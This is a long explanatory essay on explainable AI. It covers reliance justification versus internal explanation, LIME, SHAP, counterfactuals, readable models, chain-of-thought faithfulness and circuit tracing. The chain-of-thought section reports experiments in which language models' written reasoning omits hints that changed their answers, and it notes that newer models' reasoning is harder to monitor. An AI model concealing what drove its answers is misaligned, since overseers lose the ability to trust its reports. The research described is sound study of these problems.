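# Explaining why people rely on AI outputs and explaining how the AI reached them

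## What is the difference between explaining reliance and explaining the model?

Doctors, officials, recruiters and military commanders now make many decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings they cannot follow. These systems read scans, rank job applicants, score loan applications and identify targets. Explaining such a decision can mean two different things: explaining how the system got from its input to its output, or explaining why the person was right to act on that output. Research on explainable AI mostly addresses how systems reach their outputs. Some philosophers, lawyers and clinicians think that explaining the person's reliance is more feasible and is usually what matters. Others think that it cannot replace an explanation of the system.

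### A recalled patient

A radiologist reads a woman's routine screening mammogram (an x-ray of the breast) and finds nothing he would act on. He then opens the result of an AI tool, which has marked a small patch of tissue as suspicious. He looks at the patch again. It could be normal, but he is no longer sure, so he recalls her for more tests, which he would not have done without the flag.

Real screening is much like this. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large American hospital whose mammography tool drew shapes around tissue it classified as malignant and gave no further information. The radiologists had to form their own view before clicking to see the tool's marks, and they spent less than three minutes on an average case. One of them, looking at a mark on tissue that seemed to her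 perfectly normal, said "I have no idea what it's thinking." Most of her colleagues dismissed the marks they disagreed with, so a radiologist who gives way to the flag would have been an exception in that department. These tools are several years old, but a mark with no explanation shows the problem in its simplest form.

The woman wants to know why she is back at the hospital. She could be asking any of these:

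- How did the model reach the flag?
- Why did the radiologist act on it?
- Was recalling her the right decision?

These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. Suppose engineers establish that the network responded to a few specks of calcium near the edge of the patch. She now knows what triggered the flag, but she doesn't yet know whether specks like hers justify a recall. She also knows nothing new about the radiologist, who may never have noticed them.

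Whether the recall was right also depends on whether we judge it by all the facts or by what the radiologist knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson in which you come home, flip a light switch and, through an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burn your neighbour. You ought not to have flipped the switch given all the facts, but you did nothing wrong given what you knew. Similarly, if the woman's further tests find healthy tissue, she had no need to come back given all the facts. But the radiologist did not have all the facts, so whether he decided well depends on the information he had, which included the flag.

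*Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output or letting it count towards a decision. A radiologist who lets a clean result reassure him relies on the tool just as much as one who recalls a patient because of a flag. A *reliance justification* is an account of why a person or institution had good reason to rely on a system or on one of its outputs. An *internal explanation* is an account of the process inside a model that produced its output. A hospital can have a good reliance justification for the tool as a whole while a radiologist has a poor one for a particular flag, for instance because an implant makes the scan unlike any used to test the tool.

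### Why nobody can just look inside

A system is *opaque* when people cannot follow or understand its steps from input to output. In *How the Machine Thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons this can happen: secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical expertise, and the scale and character of machine learning itself.

Secrecy is the least puzzling reason a model can be opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot examine it because it is proprietary, though its documentation suggests that it isn't too complicated to understand. Disclosing the program would solve that problem. Disclosure alone would not help a radiologist who can't read a model's code, but a specialist could read it for him. Neither remedy removes the opacity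 that comes from complexity, which affects a model's developers as much as anyone.

In rough outline, the neural network in the mammography case receives the scan as a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each point. It multiplies these numbers by other numbers, its *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this process on the results, layer after layer, until it produces a score for each patch of tissue. If the score is high enough, a mark appears on the screen. Each step is easy to understand, and anyone with access to the software could print out all of them. But there may be millions of weights, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as a ragged edge or a change since last year's scan.

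A training program, not a person, set those weights. It fed the network small batches of labelled scans and adjusted the weights slightly after each batch. People may therefore fail to understand two processes, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes them using terms from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. *Training opacity* means that experts cannot say, on inspection, how the weights resulted from the training data. *Inference opacity* means that they cannot say, on inspection, why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.

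Training and inference are opaque for different reasons. Training is opaque because it is very sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples. Inference becomes opaque when a model has more parameters than human short-term memory can handle. A network with two weights could therefore be opaque in its training even though you could check its outputs by hand. The recalled woman's question about her flag is about inference, while a regulator who suspects that the tool learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner is asking about training.

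(The words "on inspection" matter. They leave open that researchers could find out by experiment what nobody can see by looking.)

It also matters who doesn't know how a system reached its output. Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses *shallow opacity* for cases in which the affected person doesn't know but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". In *standard opacity*, the experts don't know either. *Deep opacity* is a condition that even experts cannot remove with their best efforts. Müller's example comes from privacy, where nobody can know everything that a set of personal data might reveal once someone combines it with other data or applies a method not yet invented. Shallow and standard opacity look the same to the woman, but the hospital can end the shallow kind by talking to her.

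### What moved the radiologist, and what counted in favour

Philosophers of action distinguish two senses of "reason". A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor's motivating reason might instead be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, though the tax may still be a good idea.

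"Why did the radiologist rely on the flag?" can be a request for an explanation or for a justification. He may have had a queue of scans and no time to think, or he may recall everyone the tool flags out of habit. Either would explain his reliance without justifying it. A justification would have to give reasons in favour of relying on the flag, such as that the tool finds cancers radiologists miss in women like this one, and that missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test. These reasons could hold even if he never thought of them.

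Strictly speaking, habit isn't a motivating reason, since it isn't a consideration in the light of which anyone acts. The encyclopedia has a separate category for facts that merely explain an action, and uses Othello to show why it is needed. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, which is not real, but the fact that explains the killing is that he believes she was unfaithful. Similarly, a radiologist might trust the tool because he believes the hospital tested it on its own patients, when it never did. The supposed test is his motivating reason and his belief in it explains the recall, but the test can't count in favour of anything because it didn't happen. He may still have acted reasonably if he had good grounds for the belief. But his account will sound exactly like a valid reliance justification, which is a good reason not to treat a clinician's sincere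 report as conclusive.

A consideration can also favour an action by one standard and not by another. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a man who suspects he has a blood-borne infection and donates blood because the donation service will test for it and he can't be bothered to arrange a test any other way. Donating is an effective way to find out, but it's a poor choice morally, since he could go to his doctor and put nobody at risk. Similarly, fear of a lawsuit might give the radiologist a reason to recall the woman but give *her* no reason to come.

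Babic and colleagues use this distinction to argue that people subject to AI decisions need normative reasons rather than motivating ones, and they support the argument with an analogy from the courts. An American appeals judge who reviews a trial decision normally asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, not whether the trial judge was really moved by something else, such as an old sympathy with prosecutors. A hospital could review recalls in the same way. The analogy has limits, and Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. Similarly, if a clinic paid its radiologists for each recall, the woman would rightly care about motives. Motives also matter for the next patient, because someone who follows every flag out of habit will follow the bad ones too.

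### The two theses

Müller traces the worry about opacity to the ordinary human practice of justifying decisions to one another. People object when someone turns down their application without justification. For Müller, the present aim is "to enable humans who use the AI system to explain their decisions", not to have the system explain its own reasoning, which would require far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. How much these users must explain depends on the stakes, with far more required in court than in everyday matters.

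The thesis at issue sets a goal for the radiologist but leaves open how he could reach it. Some philosophers add that he can reach it even if the model remains opaque. Computational reliabilism, for instance, holds that belief in an algorithm's output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone understands how the algorithm works. Müller is much less hopeful, and argues in the same chapter that people who act under opacity often cannot give the justifications required of them. His main example is informed consent to the use of personal data, which a person can't give if she has no way of knowing what the use might reveal.

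The opposing thesis starts from that difficulty. Suppose that what makes the recall right is something in the tissue, a texture that goes with early cancer and to which the network responds, but which the radiologist cannot see. Then the reason for the decision lies inside the model, and he does not have it. He can tell the woman that there was a flag. He can't tell her what it was a response to, which is the very thing that would make sense of the recall. (Had he looked again and found a lump, he could have cited the lump and forgotten about the tool.)

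*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) develops this point with a hiring example. Herbert, a human resources manager, puts an applicant called April, a Black woman, among his top three for reasons that are good but not conclusive. An accredited AI system leaves her off its shortlist without explanation. The system may have a bug or a bias against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case the things Herbert likes about her count against hiring her. Herbert cannot tell which, so he can't weigh the system's reasons against his own, and according to the paper either choice would be arbitrary. This remains a problem even if people and systems mostly agree, because a second opinion is only worth having when it might change the decision.

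"Arbitrary" seems too strong. If Herbert knew that the system had usually been right in such disagreements, siding with it would be sensible, and Baum and colleagues concede in a note that a track record can sometimes help. They reply that Herbert and the system may have equally good records, and that success in a task like hiring is hard to measure. This reply is stronger for Herbert than for the radiologist, because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done, whereas biopsies and later scans often reveal whether a flag was right. Even in radiology, though, the record is incomplete. Lebovitz and colleagues could not determine whether patients did better or worse when radiologists ignored the tool, because nobody had full information on the patients' later health.

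A track record doesn't address another part of Baum and colleagues' argument. If Herbert follows a biased system, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so in their view he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. A good overall success rate would not have prompted him to check how applicants with similar profiles fared. He might have grown suspicious and checked if he had learned that her college, hobbies and postcode weighed heavily in the ranking.

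### Feasible and sufficient

An explanation is *feasible* if someone can produce it with the methods and time available, and *sufficient* if it answers what the other person asked. The claim that reliance is easier to explain than the model is about feasibility, so it doesn't show that explaining reliance is sufficient.

A hospital could quickly tell the woman that the regulator approved this tool and that hospital protocol is to recall any patient whose flag the radiologist can't rule out. This partly explains why the hospital relies on the tool, but it may be false as an account of what persuaded this radiologist. It also doesn't explain what was wrong with her scan.

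Internal explanations can fail in the same way. The vendor could easily print every multiplication the network performed on her scan. The printout would be complete and accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone understand why the network flagged the scan. A readable account might not be enough either. As critics cited by Hatherley and colleagues point out, explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to accept it. For example, the network might have responded to a texture that no one has ever linked to cancer.

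Hatherley and colleagues also describe three worries, identified by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, about a clinician who can't understand a model's output. The clinician may not be justified in accepting it, may fail to detect that bias or a spurious correlation has corrupted it, and may be unable to resolve a disagreement with it rationally. As Hatherley and colleagues argue, information about a system's reliability can help with justification in some situations, and people can provide it without examining the model's internal workings. This information is much less helpful to a radiologist who wants to know whether an old scar triggered a particular flag.

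## Can anyone show why a predictive model gave a particular output?

If a radiologist suspects that an old scar triggered a flag, an engineer could grey out the scar on the digital image and run the tool again. If the flag disappeared, the scar probably contributed to it. This test doesn't require looking at the model's weights. Most methods for explaining models that score or classify build on the same idea of changing the input to see how the output changes. They produce *post hoc explanations*, which are accounts of an output that a separate method generates afterward, often by approximating the model with a simpler one.

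### LIME: a simple model around one case

Greying out one patch is weak evidence, since the scar might matter only in combination with the tissue beside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that repeats the experiment many times. They called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", where "model-agnostic" means that it works on any model. For a single scan, it goes like this:

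1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results. The formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each patch that is present, and uses only a handful of patches.

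The patches with the largest amounts are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates it, with $\pi_x$ giving more weight to errors closer to the case $x$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity in $g$. The procedure is the same for a loan application, with altered incomes and debts in place of grey patches.

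LIME can reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can check these counts in the training data, so the evidence for the fault doesn't come from LIME alone.

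LIME works poorly when the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case, because no simple formula will imitate it well, though users can measure how bad the fit is. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia is everywhere. LIME would fail in the same way on a mammography tool that responded to the overall brightness of a scan.

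### SHAP: dividing a score among features

Another popular method, SHAP (for "Shapley additive explanations"), divides a model's score among the features of the case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values split a group's winnings or costs among its members. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and Bob adds $10 by joining. If Bob books first, the ride costs $15 because his rating is worse, and Alice adds $5. Each should pay the average of their two amounts, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

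SHAP treats features like passengers. It starts from a baseline, which is the score you would expect if you knew nothing about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the score, and averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

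where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected score when you know only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties they think desirable. One is that the baseline and the contributions sum exactly to the model's score.

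Even with these guarantees, two very different models can receive the same explanation. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a refusal score. Rule A gives a score of 1 if income is low *and* debt is high, and 0 otherwise. Rule B adds half a point for low income and half a point for high debt. The applicant whose score we want to explain has both problems, and the baseline applicant has neither.

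| What the applicant has | Score under Rule A | Score under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 0 | 0.5 |
| High debt only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, each comes first in half of the orderings. Under Rule A, low income adds nothing if it comes first and a full point if it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$$

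Under Rule B, it adds half a point either way:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5$$

Debt also gets 0.5 under both rules, by the same arithmetic. If the applicant pays off her debt, her refusal score falls from 1 to 0 under Rule A, but only to 0.5 under Rule B, where she may still be refused the loan. "Income 0.5, debt 0.5" is a correct SHAP explanation under both rules, so she can't work out from it whether paying off the debt will be enough.

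(A different baseline makes the match less exact without making the numbers much more helpful. Suppose the baseline is the average over all applicants, of whom a fifth have low incomes and a fifth have high debts, independently. Each feature then gets 0.48 under Rule A and 0.40 under Rule B. Few applicants would guess from this difference that one of the rules lets them off entirely for fixing one problem.)

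Some versions of SHAP also report the joint effects of features. This would distinguish the two rules, because under Rule A the whole point comes from the two features together. But ten features make 45 pairs, plus all the larger combinations.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

The applicant wanted to know what would happen if she paid off her debt. *Counterfactual explanations* address questions like hers directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. A program finds such statements by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces a different result. It can check each one by running the model, so they are exactly true of the model.

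Which change is smallest depends on how you measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The network predicted below-average grades for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under a plain measure of distance, the student would have needed to be white and have a grade average of 5.3 to get an average prediction, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Under a measure that allows for how much each variable usually varies, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the student still had to be white.

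If a rejected job applicant is told that he would have been accepted had he been white, he can't use this as advice, but it is good evidence that the model depends on race. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that advice has to concern things people can change, while complaints of discrimination usually concern things they can't, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Usually many counterfactuals are true at once. The same applicant might also have been accepted with another year's experience, and an employer who can choose which counterfactual to disclose will prefer that one. Checking forbidden features one by one is not enough. A woman who isn't white might still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man who isn't white, but accepted as a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially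 with the number of features.

Counterfactuals also leave out how one change causes others. Wachter and colleagues leave this out deliberately, because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how the omission can mislead. A bank tells a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She raises her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. But the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old earning $50,000, and the model may treat her differently now. It might even accept her with $14,000 and refuse her with $15,000. She can't tell from the bank's statement, which could be true even if the model behaved very strangely in other cases.

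Their remedy is an "explanation card" on which the provider must state the limits of its advice. In an example using German credit data, a refused applicant learns that savings above 100 Deutschmarks will be enough as long as he doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or another dependant could change the result. This seems a clear improvement, but it requires the bank to work out where its advice stops holding, which is much easier for a decision tree, as in this example, than for a large network.

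### What can anyone conclude from an explanation?

LIME and SHAP explanations also depend on choices that readers seldom see, such as how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance, what replaces a missing patch, and what baseline SHAP uses. Common versions of SHAP treat features as independent, so they may run the model on impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years' work experience. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that explanations are sensitive to such settings and that different methods tend to give widely different results. A dishonest company can exploit this by developing a model whose explanations always look harmless.

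Two methods can disagree and both be right. LIME estimates how the model behaves near the case, while SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far from it. But knowing this does little to help a loan officer who has two conflicting lists of factors.

The same 2025 paper gives a mathematical reason to doubt how much explanations reveal about a model. Suppose you know only that a bank's model is some kind of decision tree, and you have seen its output for one applicant. A huge number of trees would fit that output. An explanation rules out some of them, and the paper calls it *informative* only if the remaining set of trees has lower Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. In general, SHAP is not informative about decision trees, and counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions. Explanations become informative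 if you already know that the model is simple, such as a tree with few levels, or if the provider vouches that the same explanation holds for all similar people.

This result is about what can be inferred from an explanation alone. The researchers who studied the newsgroup classifier also knew which words relate to religion and could search the data. Even a hint can be useful to a developer who is looking for bugs, but refused applicants usually can't investigate one.

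Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a rejected loan applicant cannot use popular explanation methods to show that the decision was a mistake. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved her chances, and that this odd result reflects a real flaw in the model. If LIME's formula fits the model well enough, it follows that the model's estimates are inaccurate for someone similar to her. A counterfactual can show slightly more, namely that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar. Neither method shows that the model was wrong about *her*, and most models are wrong about someone. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they are even more pessimistic because these values depend heavily on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

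Other evidence would help the applicant more. She might find an error in her file that changes the result when corrected, or have relevant facts that the model never considered. She might also learn that the lender could just as reasonably have chosen other models that would have accepted her.

"Mistake" here means a mistake by the lender's own standards, such as refusing someone who would have repaid. Explanations can be more useful for challenging decisions that are wrong for other reasons. Huang and Grote think a rejected applicant who learns he would have been accepted if he were white already has grounds to demand a review, whether or not race was the main reason for the rejection. Post hoc explanations can therefore support some challenges, but they will give little help to an applicant who suspects an ordinary mistake.

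### Are these explanations rationalisations?

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argued in "The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'" (2023) that post hoc methods do something like rationalising, which is giving respectable reasons for a decision made on other grounds. Babic and colleagues repeat the charge. They imagine a bank whose opaque model refuses a loan to Steve. LIME, a post hoc method, constructs a simple formula that would also refuse Steve, and the bank presents the formula's coefficients to him as its reasons. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different coefficients from the same model, because each formula approximates the model only for cases close to the applicant's. On their view, Steve gets a story that fits his refusal but learns nothing about the process that led to it.

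Income might really matter more in Steve's case than in Stacey's, just as a curve can have different slopes at different points, so the difference between them is a weak objection by itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a more worrying example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's reoffending scores. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Like a rationalisation, such an imitation can match the outputs while misrepresenting the reasons for them.

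Explanations can also give too little information to be much use. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence that it is a husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it is a flute. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

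Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend these methods. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match what went on in their heads either, and that we rely on them anyway. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false if you take them literally. What a doctor needs, on this view, is a working grasp of the system, such as being able to predict how its output would change if the input did. They cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations improved this ability. (Whether people then make better decisions is a further question.)

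They also concede that a good justification can be a bad guide to what to do next. In a note about Babic and Cohen's article, they describe a manager who rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money. The lack of money is real and a good reason to reject the proposal. But the manager is actually worried about how the changes would affect their own role, and would still reject it if the money became available.

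The charge of rationalisation therefore matters more for some people than for others. If a saliency map prompts a radiologist to look again at a patch of tissue, he can judge the tissue for himself, so it matters little whether the map was faithful. Steve is in a worse position, because he might spend two years raising his income because of a coefficient and still be rejected by the bank's model.

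### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's solution is to stop explaining opaque models after the fact and, for high-stakes decisions, to use models that people can read. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned model that consists of three rules. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
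- The person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate. The rules may be objectionable (the first counts against every young man), but a defendant can see exactly what to object to and can also check the inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

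The algorithm that found these rules minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching through all possible lists of rules is very hard in general, but for the Florida data the algorithm found the best list in under a minute.

Many people assume that such simplicity makes models less accurate. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. The American defence research agency DARPA illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart when it announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, but Rudin observes that the chart was not based on data.

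The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that a short list of rules can match a neural network. Rudin has better evidence. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants were supposed to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team built a readable model instead and won a prize. On this data, readable models performed as well as opaque ones with explanations. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped Rudin's team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly.

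Rudin suggests that readable models may do so well because finite, noisy data often allow many different models with about the same accuracy, and a large and varied collection like this probably includes a simple one. The argument is plausible for loans and arrests, where chance plays a large part and no model can predict very well, but weaker for tasks like recognising a bird in a photograph, where there is much less noise. If many equally good models exist, then some people refused a loan by one model would have been accepted by another, which Freiesleben and colleagues recognise as a ground for complaint.

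This evidence is from 2018 or earlier, and most of it concerns tables of data whose columns have clear meanings. Within those limits, it is fairly persuasive. A lender or court that uses an opaque model on such data should at least have tried a readable one first.

### Why images and text are harder

A short list of rules about the pixels in a mammogram would be easy to read but useless, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. If the patient stands slightly differently, the same pixel will show different tissue. In a table of loan applicants, by contrast, "income" means the same thing in every row.

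Rudin therefore looks for a different kind of readability in images. Experts often explain how they classify a picture by pointing to parts of it, and Rudin's collaborators built a network that works similarly. During training, it picks out parts of the training images as typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by adding up how closely its parts resemble these examples. Because the network uses these resemblances to decide, nobody has to approximate the network afterwards to explain its decision. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones the researchers built them from.

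A mammography tool of this kind could show the radiologist a patch from an earlier patient who had cancer and report that the new patch resembles it. That would be much more helpful than a bare mark, because he could compare the two. But ordinary deep-network layers would still compute the resemblance, so if the patches looked nothing alike to him, he still wouldn't know what the network had responded to.

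Text poses a similar problem. You can easily build a readable model that gives points for particular words, but "no sign of cancer" and "sign of cancer" differ by one word, whose effect depends on the words around it. Models that handle context well are enormous. Babic and colleagues call readable models laudable where people can build them, but warn that an equally good simple model may not always exist. They think this worry is most pressing for large general-purpose models.

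## Can a language model's reasoning be read from its words or its internals?

A doctor can ask a language model why it suggested a diagnosis, which a radiologist can't do with a mammography tool. The model will almost always reply with a fluent explanation, and many current models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Explaining a language model would be easy if this text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer.

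*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have. It is *plausible* if people find it coherent and understandable, *useful* if it helps them do something such as make a better decision, and *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can easily produce plausible explanations. Sun warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful, and may then give users unjustified confidence or hide the model's faults.

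### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing that token. A *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit. Once the model has written "17 × 20 = 340", the 340 is part of the input for every later token, much as a person doing long multiplication on paper can look back at earlier steps.

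A model's written reasoning can be part of what causes its answer. If the answer to a long calculation is wrong, a mistake in the middle of the written steps is probably the reason. But the model also has the original question as input at every step, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The model can also reach an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to make the written steps an accurate record of how the model reached them.

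### Experiments with hints

One way to check whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer is to plant one and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way on multiple-choice questions from 13 difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the researchers rearranged the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

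The explanations were often persuasive. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the bias, it called the sentence implausible because the phrase isn't common in football and probably belongs to another sport. A reader who didn't know about the worked examples would have attributed the mistake to ignorance of football.

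Those models were not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that were trained to do so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. After an adjustment for switches expected by chance, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

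Chen and colleagues also trained Claude further on hard problems, rewarding correct answers, in the hope that it would rely more on its written reasoning. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

These experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. They provide less evidence about whether the rest of the text is accurate. A hint is also unusually easy for a model to use without mentioning it, because copying "C" takes no reasoning. A model that needs twenty steps to solve a problem, and can't do them all internally, has to write some of them out, where a reader can check them.

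That protection weakens as models learn to do more of their reasoning internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which roughly means that a reader is less likely to catch a problem. Neither finding shows that a particular chain of thought is false, but the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning is weaker for these models than for those Chen and colleagues tested.

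### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to identify the computations inside a neural network and test them by intervening on them. Neurons, which carry out the sums in each layer, are the obvious units to study, but early researchers found *polysemantic* neurons, which seemed to serve several unrelated functions. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

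Researchers therefore began to study networks through a more readable stand-in. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a *replacement model* to reproduce the activity of Haiku's neurons with 30 million *features*. These are artificial neurons that are usually inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. They labelled each feature by reading text that activated it.

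For a single prompt, they then traced how the features affected one another, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In simplified form, the input to each feature is a sum:

$$\text{input to feature } t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}+e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. The last term, $e_t$, is what the features don't account for. In an *attribution graph*, each feature is a point and each important term of the sum is an arrow. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that do some job together.

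Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the memorised link as well.

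The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This experiment changed a step in the middle, so it is much better evidence that the step exists than LIME can provide by changing only the input and watching the output.

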